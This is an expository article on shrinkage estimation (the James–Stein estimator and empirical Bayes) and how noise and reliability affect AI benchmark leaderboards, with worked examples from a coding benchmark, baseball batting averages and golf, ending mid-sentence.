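# Shrinkage estimation of skill from noisy scores, and how reliably benchmarks rank AI models

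## What a test score says about skill

A test score reflects both the test taker's skill and the luck of that day's questions. Shrinkage estimation is a family of statistical methods that allow for luck by moving each raw score toward a common value, usually the group average. They move scores further when luck accounts for more of the differences between them. The best-known method, the James–Stein estimator, grew out of a 1955 result by the statistician Charles Stein. Morris and Lysy recount in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) that when there are three or more averages to estimate, a rule of this sort is more accurate overall than the raw averages, whatever the true values are.

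A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. An evaluation suite bundles several benchmarks together, and a leaderboard lists models in order of score. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes leaderboards as the main way researchers report progress. It adds that the rankings guide people's choice of model, even though they usually come as single numbers with no estimate of uncertainty.

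In a typical example, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 software engineering tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3 points out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second with 63.7. If the engineers who wrote these tasks wrote 100 new ones of the same kind, would Opus still be ahead?

Opus would probably lead again on a second set of tasks, but this is far from certain. The 95% interval for its lead of 3.6 points runs from −1.4 to +9.7, which implies a typical error of about 2.8 points. The lead on a second set of tasks would have an independent error of about the same size, so the two leads would typically differ by about 4 points (2.8 × √2). If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the two models, the chance that Opus leads again is about 82%. The real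 figure is probably a little lower, since a model that finishes first is more likely to have had good luck than bad. Vrdoljak and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from gaps of less than about 5 points.

The order is much less reliable on shorter tests. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) took small samples of questions from MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000, and checked how often a sample put two models in the same order as the full benchmark did. For models 2 points apart, samples of ten questions agreed with the full benchmark at most 65% of the time, whichever method selected the questions. With 500 questions, many methods, including random sampling, agreed more than 90% of the time.

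### Skill plus noise

A trial is one scored attempt, such as a hole of golf or one run of a model on one question. Latent skill is the score a player or model would average over unlimited trials of the same kind. Nobody ever observes it directly. The usual model of a test says that the measured score X is latent skill θ (theta) plus an error ε (epsilon):

X = θ + ε

The error is sampling noise, the part of the score that comes from which trials happened to turn up. It averages zero over many tests and is unrelated to the test-taker's skill. Psychologists have used this model, called classical test theory, for about a century. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that nearly all current AI evaluations rely on it implicitly, because it justifies reporting a plain average. *Luck and Skill in Tournament Golf* (Stigler and Stigler, 2018) adds a term for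 daily par, which accounts for whatever made the course harder or easier for everybody that day.

The definition of skill includes the words "of the same kind" because a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark can differ from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Latent skill here means generalized accuracy, since the aim is to learn how a model would do on new questions.

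Under this definition, any advantage that persists from trial to trial also counts as skill. Stigler and Stigler accept this for golf, treating a player who seems to be lucky year after year as skilled. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, each model worked through its own provider's tools, so a model with better tools would benefit on every task. That benefit would be included in θ, and more trials would not remove it.

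Averaging more trials reduces noise at a known rate. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. If one trial has noise variance σ², the average of N independent trials has noise variance σ²/N. Its square root, σ/√N, is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the skill behind it. For example, if a model answers 60% of questions correctly and each answer is scored 0 or 1, then σ² = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so 100 questions give a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes 400 questions.

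Five runs on the same task are not independent because they share that task's difficulty, so ExpertCrowd-SWE's 500 runs per model are equivalent to far fewer than 500 independent trials. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore average the five runs first and compute the standard error from the 100 task averages, which gives about 2.4 points for Opus. The choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers are separate sources of noise, and they can differ greatly in size. Many evaluation pipelines, as *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* complains, treat a language model as if it gave the same output every time.

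### Reliability

So far this concerns one model at a time. A comparison needs one more quantity, the variance of latent skill across the whole group, which has the symbol τ² (tau squared). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, and the covariance between skill and noise is zero because luck is unrelated to skill. So the measured scores of the group have variance

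Var(X) = τ² + σ²/N

and the share of it that comes from skill is the reliability,

B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/N).

B ranges from 0, when luck explains all the differences between scores, to 1, when it explains none of them. (With right-or-wrong questions, the noise depends somewhat on skill, so using a single σ² for everyone is an approximation, though a decent one unless scores are near 0 or 100%.) The same ratio has other names in other fields. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies it to ranking AI models and calls it the "generalizability coefficient".

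A test's reliability depends on the group taking it. Stigler and Stigler imagine a tournament between 156 clones of the best golfer in the world. The clones are equally skilled, so τ² is zero and luck alone decides the winner. Rendleman (2020), in *The relative roles of skill and luck within 11 different golfer populations*, found a milder version of this effect in real golf, where luck plays a larger part among better players.

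The published results for ExpertCrowd-SWE show the same thing in one table. The seven scores run from 32.2 to 67.3 and have a variance of about 221. Going by the standard errors, noise contributes only about 4.5 of that, so B for the seven models is roughly 0.98. Even so, the test can't settle which of the top two is better. At the bottom, Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 lie within 1.3 points of one another, which is closer than three equally skilled models would usually score, given the noise. For those three alone, B could be close to zero. High reliability for a mixed group mostly shows that the test can distinguish the strong models from the weak ones.

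B also depends on the test. Four of the seven models score within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, but are spread over 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Scores are especially close together when the strongest models have nearly maxed out a benchmark, which evaluators then call saturated. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to look out for saturation when choosing tests for leading models.

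There is some direct evidence that the ratio matters more than either of its parts. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied whether the order of small models on a benchmark predicts the order of larger models trained on the same data. Neither the spread between models nor the noise was a good predictor by itself of how often the order held, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it. They measured spread by the range of the scores and noise by the variation in a model's score late in training. These are not quite τ² and σ²/N, but the same reasoning applies.

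### Regression to the mean

Suppose a group of models with latent skills that average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, takes a test of 100 right-or-wrong questions. The skill variance is 25 and the noise variance is 24, so the measured scores have a variance of 49, a standard deviation of 7, and a reliability of 25/49, or about 0.51. One model scores 74. What score should we expect from it on a second test with 100 fresh questions?

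Write the two scores as X₁ = θ + ε₁ and X₂ = θ + ε₂. They have θ in common and nothing else, so their covariance is τ², and dividing by the variance of the scores gives a correlation of exactly B. With μ for the group average, the best straight-line prediction of the second score is

μ + B(X₁ − μ) = 60 + 0.51 × 14 ≈ 67.

A model that scores 74 on the first test should score about 67 on the second, even though its skill has not changed. A score of 74 could come from a model with a skill of 74 and average luck, or from one with a skill of 67 and good luck, and this group has many more models of the second kind. The luck doesn't carry over to the second test. By the same arithmetic, a model that scored 46 should rise to about 53. This is regression to the mean, and noise alone is enough to cause it. It also works in reverse, so models that score 74 on the second test will have averaged about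 67 on the first. The standard deviation for the whole group is still 7 on the second test, because other models get lucky that time.

A longer test weakens the effect. With 400 questions, the noise variance falls to 6 and B rises to 0.81. A model that scored 74 should therefore get about 71 next time.

Bayesian statistics uses different terms for the same calculation. The prior is the assumed distribution of skill in the population before seeing any scores, which in the example is a spread of 5 points around 60. The posterior mean is the expected skill given the score, which here is the average latent skill of all models that would score 74 on this test. If skill and noise both follow bell curves, the posterior mean is 67. This equals the predicted second score because the noise in a new score averages zero.

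### Estimating, ordering, and naming the leader's skill

A method that works well for one use of a table of scores may work badly for another. Someone deciding whether a model is good enough for a job needs an estimate of that model's skill. Given the right prior, the posterior mean is the best estimate under squared error, the usual penalty. But Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, warn that posterior means can do poorly at ranking a group or at showing how widely its skills are spread. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006), in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, state that no single set of estimates can be optimal for the individual values, the ranks and the spread at once.

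Ordering the group is a separate task from estimating each score, because only comparisons count. Adding ten points to every score would make the estimates wrong but leave the order unchanged. The goal is to find each model's true rank, which Neuhof and Benjamini define as one plus the number of models with a higher true score, but a leaderboard shows the rank by measured score. *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* distinguishes ranking everybody as accurately as possible from identifying, say, the top 10%, where the only mistakes that matter are models placed on the wrong side of the cutoff.

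Kendall's tau measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree (it is unrelated to the τ² above). It is the share of all pairs of models that both orderings rank the same way, minus the share that they rank in opposite ways. Five models make ten pairs, so if two of those pairs are reversed, tau is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Identical orderings give 1, exact opposites give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

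If skill and noise follow bell curves, the expected tau between two tests of the same group is (2/π) arcsin B, where B is the reliability. In the example with 100 questions, tau is 0.34, so about 67% of pairs keep their order from one test to the next. With 400 questions, tau is 0.60 and about 80% of pairs keep their order. These percentages are averages over all pairs, so pairs with similar skill keep their order less often.

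Luck causes the most error when readers take a new top score as the leader's skill, because first place goes to the model with the best combination of skill and luck. The leader's skill may also differ from the highest skill in the group. *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009) treats predicting the highest skill as a separate problem. Suppose twenty models from the group above take the 100-question test. On average, the top score will be about 73, but the model that earned it will have a latent skill of about 67. The most skilled of the twenty will have a latent skill of about 69 and will often not be in first place.

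## The James–Stein estimator and why it beats the raw averages

The example of regression to the mean assumed that we knew the group's average skill (60) and the standard deviation of skill within it (5 points). In practice, we know neither. The James–Stein estimator uses the scores themselves to estimate how far to shrink them.

### Stein's result

Suppose k models have latent skills θ₁ to θₖ and measured averages X₁ to Xₖ. The noise in each average follows a normal distribution with the same known variance, v = σ²/N, and is independent across models. A method's total squared error is the sum of (estimate − θᵢ)² over all k models, and its risk is the average of that error over the noise, with the skills held fixed. The raw averages have a risk of kv whatever the skills are, because each one contributes v.

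One method dominates another if its risk is never higher and is sometimes lower. A method is admissible if nothing dominates it. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that the raw averages are admissible for one or two means and inadmissible for three or more. Stein had expected the opposite for three or more, and he thanked the statisticians John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to change his mind.

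Stein's informal argument is that raw averages are too spread out. Measure every score from some reference point chosen in advance, and call that point zero. On average,

ΣXᵢ² = Σθᵢ² + kv,

because noise adds v to each expected square. When k is large, the luck of individual models mostly cancels in the sum, so ΣXᵢ² is almost certain to be close to this value. Anyone who sees the scores can therefore be nearly sure that the skills are closer to zero, as a group, than the scores are. Reporting the raw averages ignores this.

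Brandwein and Strawderman (2012), in *Stein Estimation for Spherically Symmetric Distributions*, show how far to go. Multiply every score by 1 − a. The risk is then

k(1 − a)²v + a²Σθᵢ².

The first term is the noise that remains, and the second is the error from pulling the estimates away from the truth. The best choice is a = kv/(kv + Σθᵢ²), which is always above zero, so a little shrinkage is always better than none. The skills θᵢ are unknown, but the denominator is the expected value of ΣXᵢ², so we can substitute the observed value to get a ≈ kv/ΣXᵢ². This approximation is accurate when there are many means, but with only one or two it is so inaccurate that the benefit disappears.

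### The rule and an example

In 1961 Stein and a student, Willard James, published an explicit rule. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, replaced the k above with k − 2:

θ̂ᵢ = (1 − (k − 2)v / ΣXⱼ²) Xᵢ, for k ≥ 3.

If all the skills are zero, this rule has a risk of 2v, however many means there are. With 20 means, that is a tenth of the risk of the raw averages. As the skills move away from zero, the risk rises toward kv but never reaches it. James and Stein also showed that the part of the error that depends on the choice of multiplier averages at most 2v, so even someone who knew the true skills and multiplied all the scores by the best possible number would beat the rule by at most 2v in total.

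Zero is a poor reference point for benchmark scores, since no one expects the models to score nothing. The usual target is the group mean X̄, an idea that Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, credit to the statistician Dennis Lindley. Write S for the sum of squared deviations from the group mean, Σ(Xⱼ − X̄)². The rule becomes

θ̂ᵢ = X̄ + (1 − (k − 3)v / S)(Xᵢ − X̄), for k ≥ 4.

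The deviations always add up to zero, so only k − 1 of them can vary freely. This version therefore uses k − 3 instead of k − 2 and needs at least four means.

Suppose eight models each answer their own 100 questions and score 62, 60, 58, 56, 54, 52, 50 and 48%. (If they all answered the same questions, their luck would be partly shared, which changes the calculation.) The group mean is 55. The noise variance at that level is 0.55 × 0.45 / 100, or 24.75 squared percentage points. The deviations are 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7, and their squares add up to S = 168. The shrinkage factor is

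1 − (5 × 24.75)/168 ≈ 0.26.

Each model keeps about a quarter of its distance from the mean.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score (%) | 62 | 60 | 58 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 50 | 48 |
| James–Stein estimate (%) | 56.8 | 56.3 | 55.8 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 53.2 |

The gap between first and last falls from 14 points to 3.7. Shrinking the same scores toward zero would have almost no effect. ΣXⱼ² is 24,368, so the shrinkage factor would be 0.994 and the score of 62 would become 61.6. Both versions beat the raw averages in theory, but they gain more when the target is closer to the true skills.

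If the scores lie very close together, S is small and the factor turns negative, which reverses the models' order. If the eight scores were 60, 58, 57, 56, 54, 53, 52 and 50, for example, S would be 78 and the factor −0.59, so the model that scored 60 would get an estimate of 52.1 and drop from first place to last. Eight equally skilled models would produce a negative factor about a third of the time. The remedy is to replace any negative factor with zero, which gives every model the group mean. This version is called the positive-part James–Stein estimator, and Efron and Morris note that it has lower risk than the original for every set of true values.

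The original James–Stein rule is inadmissible. The positive-part version is too, because admissible rules have to be smooth and this one has a kink where its shrinkage factor reaches zero. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, point out that for five or more means, some known rules are admissible and also dominate the raw averages. Those rules are more complicated, though, and the simple ones have nearly the same risk, so most people have little reason to switch.

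### Why the total error falls

The proof is short, and it also yields a way to estimate the risk from the data. Write any method as the raw score minus a pull, θ̂ᵢ = Xᵢ − hᵢ, where the pull hᵢ may depend on all k scores. The squared error for model i is

(θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)² = (Xᵢ − θᵢ)² − 2(Xᵢ − θᵢ)hᵢ + hᵢ².

The first term has an average of v. The last term depends only on the scores, so we can calculate it. The middle term is harder because it contains the unknown skill θᵢ.

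Stein's lemma removes it. If X follows a bell curve with mean θ and variance v, and h is a smooth function, then

E[(X − θ)h(X)] = v E[h′(X)],

where E stands for the average over the noise. To see why, let φ be the bell curve's density. Its slope is φ′(x) = −(x − θ)φ(x)/v, so (x − θ)φ(x) equals −vφ′(x). The left side of the lemma is therefore −v∫hφ′. Integration by parts moves the derivative from φ to h and flips the sign, which gives v∫h′φ, the right side. (The boundary terms vanish because the bell curve dies away so fast.) With several scores, the lemma applies to each one in turn while the others stay fixed.

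Adding up over all k models gives

risk = kv + E[Σhᵢ² − 2vΣ ∂hᵢ/∂Xᵢ].

The true skills no longer appear inside the brackets. The risk still depends on them, since they affect which scores occur, but kv plus the bracketed quantity is an unbiased estimate of the risk, computable from one set of scores. *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Stein, 1981) gave such an estimate for an arbitrary method.

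Now take the pull toward zero, hᵢ = cvXᵢ/T, where T = ΣXⱼ² and c is a constant still to choose. The squared pulls add up to c²v²/T. The derivative of hᵢ with respect to Xᵢ is

cv(1/T − 2Xᵢ²/T²),

and summing this over the k models gives cv(k − 2)/T. The −2 comes from the fact that raising one score also raises T, which weakens the pull. Substituting both sums,

risk = kv − c[2(k − 2) − c] v² E[1/T].

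The raw averages have risk kv, so the method wins whenever c[2(k − 2) − c] is positive. That happens for any c between 0 and 2(k − 2), and there are such values only if k is at least 3. The gain is largest halfway along, at c = k − 2, which is the James–Stein rule. Its risk is

kv − (k − 2)²v² E[1/T].

T is always positive, so this is below kv for every possible set of skills. (The pull is infinite at the single point where every score is exactly zero. A more general version of the lemma, which Brandwein and Strawderman describe, takes care of that.)

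For the group-mean version, we rotate the coordinates so that one carries the mean and the other k − 1 carry the deviations. The noise in the new coordinates is still independent with variance v. Leaving the mean unchanged and applying the same argument to the deviations gives a total risk of kv − (k − 3)²v² E[1/S].

For the eight models, the raw averages have a risk of 8 × 24.75 = 198. The estimated risk of the James–Stein estimates is 198 − 25 × 24.75²/168, or about 107. The typical error per model therefore falls from 5.0 points to about 3.7, though the 3.7 is rough because it is estimated from only eight scores.

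The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, the amount by which it is wrong on average. The raw averages have no bias, but they vary a lot from one test to the next. Shrinkage lowers the expected squared error because it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it adds. Vassend and colleagues discuss a critic, Aris Spanos, who would rule out any biased estimator because he sees the purpose of estimation as finding the true value. They reply that real datasets are finite, and that with finite data it is reasonable to prefer a method with smaller expected error.

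The statistician Stephen Stigler offered a more visual explanation, based on a plot of skill against score with one point per model. Two least-squares lines can be fitted to the points. One is best for predicting scores from skills, and the raw averages correspond to that line. The other is flatter and is best for predicting skills from scores, which is the actual task. With only two points, the lines coincide because each passes through both points. The picture helps, but it isn't a proof. It suggests that three means are enough for shrinking toward the group mean, while the theorem needs four.

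### The same rule from an estimated prior

A second derivation of the rule gives the shrinkage factor a more natural meaning. Assume that the skills come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². As before, the posterior mean is μ + B(Xᵢ − μ), where the reliability B is τ²/(τ² + v). The only unknowns are μ and B.

The scores can supply both. Under this assumption they follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ² + v, so X̄ is a natural estimate of μ. S divided by τ² + v has a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of k − 1 squared standard normal variables. The average of 1 over a chi-square variable with m degrees of freedom is 1/(m − 2). Here m is k − 1, so

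E[(k − 3)v/S] = v/(τ² + v) = 1 − B.

It follows that 1 − (k − 3)v/S is an unbiased estimate of B, and putting it into the posterior mean gives exactly the James–Stein rule. The shrinkage factor of 0.26 for the eight models is an estimate of their test's reliability. Widely spread scores make S large and the estimate close to 1, so the rule barely changes them. If the scores are tightly bunched, as they would be if the differences were mostly noise, the rule pulls them strongly toward their mean.

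Estimating the prior gives only a little higher risk than knowing it. In the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, Bradley Efron calculates the increase when the mean of the prior is known and only B must be estimated. With ten means and equal skill and noise variances, the risk is 20% above the best possible. Estimating the mean as well raises the risk a little more. For eight models with B = 0.5, the average risk is 8v for the raw averages, 5.5v for James–Stein, and 4v for an estimator that uses the true μ and B.

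With so few models, though, the estimate of B can be far off. The eight scores have a sample variance of 168/7 = 24, slightly less than the 24.75 that noise alone would produce on average, so they give no evidence that the models differ in skill. Eight equally skilled models would give a factor of 0.26 or more about 45% of the time. Subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance would put the estimate of τ² just below zero, and every skill estimate would be 55. James–Stein doesn't shrink the scores all the way to 55 because it multiplies the noise variance by k − 3, while the subtraction in effect uses k − 1. The smaller multiplier corrects for 1/S being larger on average than 1 over the average of S.

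Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. The name comes from Herbert Robbins, who proposed a broader idea in the 1950s. Someone facing many similar problems at once can estimate the prior from all the data, without assuming it is a bell curve, and then apply Bayes' rule to each problem. Studies with thousands of parallel cases were rare at the time, so the idea had less practical influence than Stein's, which works with a handful. Robbins reserved the name for situations where a real population has a distribution to estimate. According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, Efron and Morris "hijacked" the term in 1973 for rules like James–Stein, where the prior may serve only to motivate the formula and isn't used in the proof of dominance.

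### The baseball test

For more than a decade, few people used the new rule. Efron and Morris report that John Tukey, at a statistical meeting in 1972, said it would reduce error by no more than ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris tried the rule on baseball batting averages, real data for which the answers would later be available. A batting average is the share of a player's official attempts (at-bats) that produce a hit.

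Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 major league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. They chose 45 at-bats because that was enough for the bell curve to be a fair approximation and still left most of the season to predict. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, because they expected an extreme player to be a harder test of the method. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats in either of two weekly tables.

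The noise in a batting average depends on the average itself, so Efron and Morris first used the arcsine function to convert the averages to a scale on which every player has a noise variance of about 1. On that scale the shrinkage factor was 0.209, so the estimates kept only about a fifth of the early differences between players.

The raw averages had a total squared prediction error of 17.56, about 3.5 times the James–Stein total of 5.01. The James–Stein estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. Both error totals are close to what the theory predicts. With 18 players and a noise variance of 1, the raw averages should have an error of about 18, and the unbiased risk estimate for James–Stein, computed from the first 45 at-bats alone, is about 6.1. The result does not depend on the arcsine scale. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports that on ordinary batting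 averages, the James–Stein error is 28% of the raw averages' error.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

The raw average was closer for three players, Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez. Thurman Munson had the largest error under both methods, but shrinkage halved it on the arcsine scale.

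This is one small test, and the players had similar underlying skill, which is the best case for shrinkage. Efron and Morris say that the examples in their paper were the only ones they tried, so they did not select the favorable results. The rest-of-season averages are also noisy, which adds about the same amount to the error of both methods and slightly understates James–Stein's relative advantage.

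Later work at a larger scale found smaller gains. In *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019) used 17 Facebook experiments that each compared 3 to 72 versions of a message. They treated the measured results as the truth, simulated new experiments with a fifth as many users, and applied the positive-part rule. Total squared error rose in none of the 17. It fell by around 10% in most, close to Tukey's guess, and by around 50% in two. The size of the gain depends mainly on B. Luck accounted for most of the spread in the baseball data, so there was a lot of error to remove, whereas an experiment with very many users has little noise.

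### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem holds for any fixed set of true values. The skills don't have to follow a bell curve, or come from a population at all. They also don't have to be exchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes one member of the group from another before the scores are in. Efron and Morris could put Clemente in the group because of his reputation and the guarantee still applied. But the target has to be reasonably stable. Vassend and colleagues cite a result by Perlman and Chaudhuri that choosing the target at random from near the scores can make the estimates worse than the raw averages.

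The guarantee applies to error averaged over repeated draws of the noise, so on a particular dataset the shrunken estimates may be further from the truth than the raw averages. *Confidently Comparing Estimates with the c-value* (Trippe, Deshpande and Broderick, 2022) gives an example in which the estimator with lower risk does worse on nearly 70% of simulated datasets but better by larger amounts on the rest. For James–Stein, when the true values are far apart compared with the noise, the adjustment is tiny and the raw averages are closer to the truth almost half the time.

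The James–Stein guarantee also covers only the total squared error. Stein pointed out in his first paper that other unknown means cannot make it easier to estimate θ₁ alone, so a reduction in total error has to come with a loss for some members under some true values. In his example, one of k means is √k noise standard deviations from the target, and the others are exactly at the target. The outlier contributes k to ΣXᵢ² and the noise contributes another k, so the rule multiplies everything by about a half. The outlier's estimate is then off by √k/2, a squared error of k/4. With 100 means, that is 25 times the noise variance, compared with 1 for the raw average. The other 99 squared errors shrink to a quarter of their former size and also add up to about 25. The total falls from 100 to about 50, with the outlier accounting for half of the remaining error.

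Milder cases are more typical. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten means, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4, with a noise variance of 1. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine ordinary means, but it raised the average squared error for the mean at 4 from 1.08 to 2.04. In the Facebook experiments, too, around 90% of the message versions had smaller errors after shrinkage, and the ones whose errors grew were at the extremes. Some versions of the rule cap how far any one estimate can move.

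*Weak versus strong dominance of shrinkage estimators* (De Luca and Magnus, 2021) examines a stricter standard than total squared error, using the whole matrix of squared errors, which also shows how the errors of different members are related. To dominate the raw averages by this standard, a method must estimate every weighted sum of the means at least as well as they do, including a single mean or the difference between two. No method can beat the raw averages this way, because they are admissible for a single mean.

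The James–Stein rule multiplies every model's deviation from the mean by the same number, so the models keep the order of their raw scores as long as that number is positive. If the positive-part rule sets it to zero, they all tie. Efron and Morris observe that shrinkage changes the ranking only when the noise variances differ, for example because some models had more trials than others. The rule does narrow the gaps between models, and in the example the leader's margin over second place falls from 2 points to about half a point.

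The theorem assumes a particular kind of noise and a particular penalty, but some of these assumptions are easy to relax. James and Stein extended the result to noise of unknown variance, provided there is separate data to estimate it from, and to some penalties that level off for very large errors. They also stated without proof that shrinkage can help when the noise does not follow a bell curve. But Stein warned there may be little or no improvement if the penalty is the single largest error in the group.

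For right-or-wrong questions, the theorem holds only approximately. If every model in a group has a true accuracy of either 0% or 100%, the raw scores are always exactly right. Any shrinkage makes them worse, so no shrinkage rule can dominate the raw scores. Vassend and colleagues cite a general proof that Stein's effect needs infinitely many possible values. This limitation matters little in the middle of the scale, where the bell curve describes the noise well. The method worked well on the baseball data, which were counts of hits.

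### The objection about unrelated quantities

The proof doesn't require the k means to be related, which people find paradoxical. Vassend and colleagues retell an example from Efron and Morris, who added the percentage of cars in Chicago that are foreign to the 18 batting averages. The theorem applies to all 19 quantities together, so it seems to follow that the percentage of foreign cars should change the estimate of how well Clemente bats, which is absurd.

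Another oddity is that the estimates depend on which outcome is recorded. If 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign, shrinkage lowers the estimate below 40%, because the average of all 19 percentages is about 27%. If someone instead records the 60% that are domestic, shrinkage lowers that estimate too, so the two estimates add up to less than 100%. The same thing happens if someone records Clemente's failures instead of his hits. The theorem holds either way, but the individual estimates disagree.

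The theorem is about the sum of the errors, and that sum ties the quantities together. Data on cars carry no information about batting, but from the full set of scores we can estimate how far the whole collection is from the target compared with the noise, which is enough to reduce the total error. Vassend and colleagues conclude that the right method depends on the goal. Someone who cares about each quantity individually can reasonably keep the raw averages, while someone who cares only about the total should shrink, even with the same data. They acknowledge that this conflicts with a common form of Bayesianism. If a person believes that two quantities are unrelated, data on one should not affect their estimate of the other, whereas a shared prior that pulls both toward the same point expresses a belief that they are somewhat close together.

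The objection is right that data on cars tells us nothing about a batter's skill. The theorem does not contradict this, because it concerns the sum of squared errors over all the quantities, and it is hard to think of anyone who would want to minimize that sum over batters and cars. For models on the same benchmark, the sum is a natural thing to care about, and it is usually reasonable to believe that their skills are somewhat close.

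Unrelated quantities also gain very little in practice from being shrunk together. Adding a ninth quantity to the eight models, say a share of 10% measured with the same noise, lowers the average to 50, raises S from 168 to 1,968, and raises the factor from 0.26 to 0.92. The top model's estimate is then 61.1 instead of 56.8, and the estimated saving in total squared error falls from about 91 to about 11. Shrinking all nine together still beats leaving them all alone, as the theorem guarantees, but it is much worse than shrinking only the eight models.

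Shrinkage is most useful when the true values are close together. Vassend and colleagues note that if they are close enough, shrinkage improves the estimate for every member, which removes the conflict between accuracy for the group and accuracy for the individual. They give the average heights of people in northern European countries as a case where background knowledge justifies assuming the values are close enough. They leave open how close the values must be when the scores are the only evidence.

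## How empirical Bayes separates skill from luck in golf

In the James–Stein examples, every member of the group had the same number of trials. But professional golfers play anywhere from 150 to more than 1,500 holes in a season, so some averages are more reliable than others. Golf also has unusually detailed data. The PGA Tour, the top men's professional circuit in the United States, has recorded where shots start and finish since 2003.

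### Strokes gained

A golf score counts the strokes a player needs to get the ball into the hole, but it doesn't show which strokes were good. Broadie (2012), in *Assessing Golfer Performance on the PGA TOUR*, measures each shot by how much closer it brings the player to finishing:

strokes gained = J(before) − J(after) − 1.

J is the average number of strokes that PGA Tour golfers need to finish the hole from a given position. It depends on the distance to the hole and on whether the ball is on the tee, fairway or green, or in the longer grass of the rough or in sand. The 1 counts the stroke just taken.

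Broadie gives the example of a hole that tour golfers finish in 3.2 strokes on average. Golfer A hits the first shot onto the green, 16 feet from the hole, where tour golfers need another 1.8 strokes on average. That shot gains 3.2 − 1.8 − 1 = 0.4 strokes. The putt stops an inch short, which loses 0.2, and the tap-in gains nothing. Golfer B hits a poor first shot into the rough (−0.4), chips to within four feet (+0.5) and holes the putt (+0.1). Both took three strokes and gained 0.2 in total, A with the long shot and B close to the hole. The gains on a hole always add up to the tour average minus the strokes taken, because the averages for the positions in between cancel.

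Broadie estimated J from more than eight million shots played between 2003 and 2010. Because some courses play harder than others and the weather changes, he also fitted a model in which a golfer's gain in a round is skill plus the difficulty of that course on that day plus random error. He estimated that Tiger Woods was 3.20 strokes a round better than an average field. Shots from more than 100 yards accounted for 2.08 of those strokes, shorter shots for 0.42 and putting for 0.70. Shots from more than 100 yards also accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage of the ten best golfers as a group.

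Putting skill is hard to measure because chance has a large effect on each putt. Tour golfers hole about 20% of putts from 16 feet and nearly always need two putts otherwise. Compared with the average, holing one therefore gains 0.8 strokes and missing loses 0.2. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4 strokes. Woods's putting advantage, among the largest on tour, was about 0.04 strokes per hole, a tenth of that standard deviation.

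### Golfers with different numbers of holes

In *Putting Skill as Nearly Indistinguishable from Noise*, Brill and Wyner (2025) used empirical Bayes to estimate skill at driving (the long first shot), approach play and putting. Their data come from 83 tournaments in the 2015 and 2017 seasons. They treated each golfer's season as a separate case and dropped those with fewer than 150 holes, which left 553 golfer-seasons averaging about 900 holes each.

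Brill and Wyner fitted the same two-level model to each type of shot. At the lower level, golfer i's strokes gained on a hole follow a normal distribution around that golfer's latent skill θᵢ, with variance σᵢ². At the upper level, the golfers' skills follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². They acknowledge that strokes gained on a single hole aren't really normally distributed, but they chose the model because its estimates are useful and easy to interpret.

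If golfer i averages X̄ᵢ over Nᵢ holes, the posterior mean is

θ̂ᵢ = (NᵢX̄ᵢ/σᵢ² + μ/τ²) / (Nᵢ/σᵢ² + 1/τ²).

This is a weighted average of the golfer's own results and the group mean. Each is weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The formula rearranges to the familiar form

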